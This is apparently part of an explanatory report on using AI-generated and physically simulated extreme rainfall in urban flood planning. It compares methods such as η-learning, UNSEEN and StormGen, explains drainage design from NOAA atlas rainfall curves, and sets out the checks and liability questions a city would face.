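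Generating rainfall for every hour is useful for flood planning. The researchers scaled 39 historical rainfall patterns to the same 24-hour total of 429 mm and ran them through a model of the Houston watersheds. The middle 80% of peak flows ranged from 4,090 to 10,135 cubic metres per second. Many of these storms would look the same in η-learning's daily maps.

### Comparing and combining the methods

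A planner can combine these methods. A set of physical simulations could supply rare weather and an estimate of how often it occurs, and a downscaling network could add the detail. η-learning might serve as that network where there are too few detailed maps to train a system like CPMGEM. The coarse maps would then come from simulated storms with the wind and moisture needed for the heavier rain. η-learning would still need a reference distribution for the detailed peaks, which simulations with points 60 km apart can't provide.

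The physical simulations provide the best basis for estimating how extreme the rain could be, which is the central question. η-learning has the advantage of working with very few detailed maps, but the user must specify how extreme the rain could be. The table compares the methods as researchers have tested them so far.

| Method | Where the tail comes from | Physical consistency | Computing cost | Detail |
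|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSEEN | A physical model's simulations | High, within the model's limits | High for new runs, low when reusing old forecasts | About 60 km, monthly totals in the 2017 study |
| PrecipHENS | Weather patterns that an AI model learned from ERA5 | Learned, with no guarantee | 112 GPU hours for 1,008 winters | About 28 km, every 6 hours |
| AI-guided rare-event sampling | A physical model's simulations, with an AI model choosing which to continue | High, within the model's limits | Often about a hundredth of ordinary simulation for the rarest heat waves | That of the physical model; tested on regional heat waves |
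| Industry statistical model | Extreme-value curves for each location | Limited to relationships in past storms | Low | About 28 km, daily, in the Elbe test |
| spateGAN-ERA5 | Radar for local peaks, ERA5 for the surrounding weather | Follows ERA5's rain; local detail is learned | 0.04 seconds for 8 hours over an area 336 km across | 2 km, every 10 minutes |
| StormGen | Patterns in past storms and the severity that the user requests | Learned, with a tendency to be too wet | Minutes per storm | 3 km, hourly |
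| η-learning | A distribution of peaks that the user supplies | Learned from 180 pairs, with no physical constraint | Low once trained | About 9 km, daily |

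## What a city would need before planning with generated storms

Cities already build drains for storms they have never had, but their engineers work from a rainfall amount for one place rather than a map of rainfall. Generated storms would have to provide information beyond that amount and be trustworthy enough to act on.

### How engineers size drains, culverts and dams

The rainfall amount comes from an intensity-duration-frequency curve, which gives the intensity of rain for each duration and return period. Short bursts are more intense than long spells. In the invented town used earlier, a 10-year storm might bring 30 mm in 15 minutes (an average of 120 mm an hour), 60 mm in an hour, or 125 mm in a day (about 5 mm an hour).

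The right duration depends on the catchment. Flow in a drain usually peaks once water from the farthest corner has arrived and rain is still falling on the rest. In a small paved catchment that may take 15 minutes. The simplest standard calculation is the rational method:

Q = C · i · A / 3.6.

Q is the peak flow in cubic metres per second, C is the share of the rain that runs off, i is the intensity in millimetres an hour and A is the area in square kilometres. For an area of half a square kilometre, a C of 0.7 and an intensity of 120 mm an hour, the drain has to carry 11.7 cubic metres per second. An engineer who used the daily average of 5 mm an hour instead would size the drain for about 0.5 cubic metres per second, and the street would flood.

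For larger systems, engineers build a design storm by spreading the rainfall from the curve over several hours in a standard pattern, often with the heaviest burst near the middle. They then run the storm through a computer model of the pipes.

The return period depends on what a failure would cost. Street drains typically get a 2- to 10-year storm, and culverts under major roads something nearer 50 or 100 years. For a large dam above a town, engineers often use the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), traditionally an estimate of the most rain that could physically fall on an area of a given size in a given time. The usual method takes the largest storms on record, moves them to the site if they could have happened there, and scales them up:

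scaled rainfall = observed rainfall × (highest plausible moisture / moisture in the observed storm).

A storm that brought 400 mm of rain from air holding 50 mm of water would bring 520 mm if the air could hold 65 mm. Engineers have used this kind of physical reasoning for decades to estimate the size of storms that have never been recorded. PolicyRisk summarises a provision of US law that requires the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to update these estimates within six years of a National Academies report and at least every ten years after that, allowing for a changing climate.

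### The US rainfall atlas

Most US curves come from NOAA's Atlas 14, which cities and engineers use to design stormwater works, according to WEF's *A look at the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Atlas* (2020). NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) lists volumes covering every state except Washington and Oregon, with dates from 2004 to 2024. Tennessee's volume is from 2004, before the 2021 storm at McEwen set the state's 24-hour record.

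Atlas 14 assumes that the climate of extreme rain does not change. In its successor, Atlas 15, NOAA accounts for change by using trends in observations for the first volume and climate models for the second. The full atlas will cover durations from 5 minutes to 60 days and events with a yearly chance as low as 0.1%, according to slides by Smith (2025). NOAA's questions for public reviewers refer to 90% confidence intervals and to projections for global warming of 1.5 to 5°C.

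Atlas 14 remains the standard until the new atlas's final values appear, and engineers can't count on those yet. In the summer of 2025, the US administration put the volume of projections on hold, the Daily Herald reported. After press coverage, it let NOAA continue with both volumes through fiscal year 2026, according to ABC17 News. In May 2026, NOAA expected to release preliminary estimates for the 48 contiguous states by September, followed by peer review.

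### What a whole storm adds to a design number

ASFPM's *NOAA Atlas 15 Extreme Precipitation Pilot Dataset Released for Review* describes Atlas 14 as a point-and-click system of "spatially independent" estimates. A user picks a spot and gets a rainfall estimate for it, but no indication of whether the same storm would also hit the next valley.

Suppose a city has 20 catchments, and each floods in a 100-year storm. If the catchments flood independently, at least one floods in 18% of years, but four or more flood in the same year less than once in 20,000 years. If each storm covers the whole city, all 20 flood at once in 1% of years and none flood in the rest. Both cases average 0.2 floods a year and have the same design numbers in the atlas, but the city would need very different numbers of pumps, rescue crews and hospital beds.

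Engineers partly allow for this with areal reduction factors, which lower the rainfall value at a single point to an average over a larger area. A factor helps to size one large drain or reservoir but, unlike a map, cannot show which other catchments fill up during the same storm.

The published η-learning maps are too coarse to do this inside a city. Each cell covers about 100 km², which is larger than Manhattan and almost 200 times the size of a cell in the grid NOAA used for its Atlas 15 pilot in Montana. The rainfall data behind the maps come from points 31 km apart. All 20 catchments could lie in three or four cells with nearly the same rain. The maps are better suited to showing whether two cities, or two tributaries of one river, get extreme rain on the same day, which might be more useful to a state emergency agency than to a drainage engineer.

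### From a generated map to a flood defence

If a generated map puts 200 mm of rain on the cell that contains a city, an engineer first has to work out how rare that is for the city, because η-learning matches the frequency of the highest value anywhere in the region. The atlas can help once the engineer has converted its point values to cell averages.

The next step is to add detail in space and time, because two storms with the same daily rainfall map can cause very different flooding. Suppose the drains can carry away 40 mm an hour and all the rain runs off. If the 200 mm falls evenly over 24 hours, the intensity is 8.3 mm an hour and the drains keep up. If 100 mm of it falls in one hour, the drains fall 60 mm behind. That leaves 60,000 cubic metres of water on each square kilometre, which stands 0.6 metres deep if it collects in the lowest tenth of the area.

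A generator such as the one developed at KIT produces several versions of the same rain at a resolution of 2 km and 10 minutes, so an engineer could run each of them. But it needs hourly rain as input, and η-learning supplies only one value per day. Somebody would first have to decide how the 200 mm was spread over the day, and that timing determined whether the streets flooded.

A runoff model then calculates how much water soaks in and how much reaches the drains, and a drainage model follows the drained water through the pipes. Together they need local data that a rainfall map doesn't provide, including the sewer network, how wet the ground was before the storm, and whether the river or sea was already high at the outfalls. Despot, Khurelbaatar and colleagues note that modellers often lack detailed sewer plans, and they have developed a way to construct an approximate network from the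 layout of city blocks.

A surface flood model calculates how deep the water that can't enter the pipes would be on each street. Detailed models are slow, so a city with thousands of generated storms would probably simulate only a few dozen. It should choose them by first running all the storms through a faster model, because the storm with the most rain may not cause the worst flood.

A city can estimate damage from water depth using curves that relate the two for each type of building. Suppose the 0.6 metres of water would cause $50 million of damage, and a $15 million storage tank would prevent it. If the storm has a 1% chance each year, the tank saves an average of $0.5 million a year, or $25 million over 50 years, ignoring interest and smaller floods. If the yearly chance is 0.25%, the tank saves only $6.25 million over the same period, so these savings alone don't justify building it.

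An uncertainty of that size is ordinary. In the invented town, a 172 mm day is the 100-year event if the shape parameter is 0, but it comes about once in 27 years if the parameter is 0.2. η-learning can't reduce this uncertainty, because its user supplies the frequencies. The maps would be easier to defend as a stress test, in which the city looks for what fails in nearly every storm. For example, a pumping station with its switchgear in the basement may be worth fixing whichever probability is right.

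### Checks to ask for before using the maps

The table sets out six checks that a city engineer could reasonably request, and how far Chang and Sapsis went with each.

| Check | In the η-learning paper |
|---|---|
| Test on years absent from both the training pairs and the reference distribution | No. The reference distribution used all 25 years |
| Compare with rain gauges and radar | No. All the rainfall came from ERA5-Land |
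| Withhold known storms and try to recover them | Partly. Most detailed maps were absent from the pairs, but their peaks were in the reference distribution |
| Check the shape and duration of storms | Shape partly, duration no |
| Check that the air could supply the moisture | No |
| Repeat with several assumed tails | Yes, but only as far as the rainfall maps |

The first check is the cheapest, since it needs only the existing data and a new split of the years.

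Because a gauge measures rain at only one point, the engineer should use radar, corrected with gauges, to estimate the average rainfall over each cell. Gauge archives also contain mistakes, and errors in extreme values matter most. At Murfreesboro, North Carolina, an observer recorded 11.10 inches (282 mm) during Hurricane Floyd in 1999, but the archive listed 1.10 inches. NOAA found the error while searching old records for missing extremes, some of which had been lost because floods damaged the equipment. A network that correctly generated a 280 mm day there would have looked wrong against the uncorrected archive.

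For the third check, the engineer could choose the worst storms in local memory and ask for a network trained without them. The peaks of those storms in the reference distribution would also have to be replaced with a fitted curve. StormGen's developers ran a test of this type with Hurricane Harvey. One good match among thousands of generated storms would prove little, because a generator that scatters rain widely enough will match almost anything. The engineer should also count how often the network produces storms of that size and check that they occur in the right season.

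The published version of η-learning cannot represent storm duration, but a version with hourly output could be tested simply by comparing it with official figures. USGS's *Precipitation Intensity Estimates for a One-Year Recurrence Interval* (2026) provides grids of 15-, 30- and 60-minute intensities for the contiguous United States, most of them taken from Atlas 14. If a generator gets these common bursts wrong, its rarer ones are probably wrong too.

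A rough moisture check takes one line. If moist air enters a square region through one side and drops all its water there, the average rainfall rate is

R = W · v / L,

where W is the depth of water in the air column, v is the wind speed and L is the length of the side. With 60 mm of water and a wind of 10 metres per second, a region 100 km across could get up to 518 mm in a day, and one 300 km across up to 173 mm. A map that averaged 200 mm over the larger region would need stronger winds, wetter air or inflow from several sides. The data for this exist, because in the main tests each generated map starts from a real day, for which ERA5 has the winds and humidity. The coarse maps that Chang and Sapsis generated from noise have no weather attached, so nobody could check those in the same way.

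Allowing for a warmer climate complicates the check. Climate models predict that extreme rain will increase less in summer than in other seasons over much of the United States and Europe. Paul O'Gorman's group at MIT found that changes in relative humidity, or how close the air is to saturation, play a large part in this (Chandler, 2026, *MIT researchers are mapping extreme weather risks*). Raising every storm's rainfall by 7% per degree of warming would miss this seasonal difference.

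On the last check, Chang and Sapsis trained five networks with different tails, which is more than many developers would do. But they measured the effect on map error, and a city needs to know the effect on water depth in metres. If the same tank is the best choice under all five tails, the uncertainty about the tail matters much less.

### Generated extremes in sewer research

Some urban water researchers already use generated extremes, mostly to help run existing sewers. The best-documented examples come from Kaiserslautern, where the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has a site. The researchers there use generated extremes because sewer sensors record very few floods.

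*A Bayesian Generative Adversarial Network (GAN) to Generate Synthetic Time-Series Data* (2023), a study with DFKI co-authors, deals with combined sewers, which carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes. The researchers added artificial time series from a trained generator to the training data of a flow prediction model. The model then predicted peak flow better but dry-weather flow worse.

In *Water depth prediction in combined sewer networks, application of generative adversarial networks*, Koochali, Bakhshipour and colleagues added a term to the generator's objective that emphasizes the tail of the distribution. In their case study in Kaiserslautern, the artificial data improved predictions of water depth, and a model trained only on artificial data did about as well as one trained on real data.

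These results are more useful to an operator deciding in the next hour whether to open a gate than to an engineer designing new drains. Adding generated examples of rare patterns to the training data helps a model recognise them, but the studies do not show that a generator can produce a flood well beyond the measurements, or how often such a flood would occur. The same limits apply to *Diffusion-based Time Series Forecasting for Sewerage Systems* (2025), whose model fills gaps in sensor records and forecasts the network's behaviour for operators. DFKI says it is also testing AI systems directly on Kaiserslautern's wastewater network, but its announcement gives no figures for those tests.

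### Should a city plan for imagined worst cases?

DFKI's *Cities in the climate storm*, published in April 2026, argues that cities should plan ahead with simulated scenarios rather than learn from damage after it happens. It calls this "not an option, but a duty", even for local authorities with tight budgets. Sapsis made an economic argument to Chu, saying that global systems now run so efficiently that they have little slack, and that the effects of a single extreme event can spread through supply chains, energy markets and food systems within weeks. This kind of damage depends on which systems fail together, which can't be determined from a list of design numbers.

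The choice DFKI presents is too stark, however, because a city that uses a 100-year storm or a PMP estimate is already planning for events it hasn't experienced. Generated storms would need to improve on those estimates by enough to justify the extra work.

In many places, cost is a reason not to plan with generated storms. According to WEF, states and agencies that want Atlas 14 estimates have mostly had to pay for the studies themselves. In 2020, engineers in five north-western states were still using rainfall estimates from 1961. A city relying on estimates that old would benefit more from an up-to-date rainfall curve and a survey of its pipes than from a thousand synthetic storms. Building for the worst of those storms would cost far more than generating them, and the money would come from the same budget as repairs to drains that already flood every few years.

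Generated storms also risk false precision. In *How can AI tools be used to explore unprecedented future climate*, Wood and Matthews (2026) want to use AI to look for the weather behind imagined worst cases. Yet they list as open questions whether such methods can guarantee physical plausibility in an unprecedented climate and how to stop biases from spreading. These doubts are harder to see in a detailed map than in a single number. Atlas 15 will print a 90% confidence interval beside each estimate, whereas an η-learning map shows rainfall in 12,800 cells with no interval.

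Liability is the least settled of the objections. An engineer whose culvert fails can point to an official rainfall estimate. Walker, an engineer at the University of Maryland, praised Atlas 15 in ASCE's *Good news for engineers* (2025) as a "very rigorous, peer-reviewed, publicly available dataset" that looks ahead as well as back. For probable maximum precipitation, the law that PolicyRisk summarises also requires NOAA to write national guidance to help regulators review studies. A storm from a city's own neural network would have neither kind of backing. Residents might ask why the city ignored a generated storm that later happened, or why it spent heavily on one that never came. A written policy of using generated storms only for stress tests and sizing pipes from the atlas would reduce both risks but not remove them.
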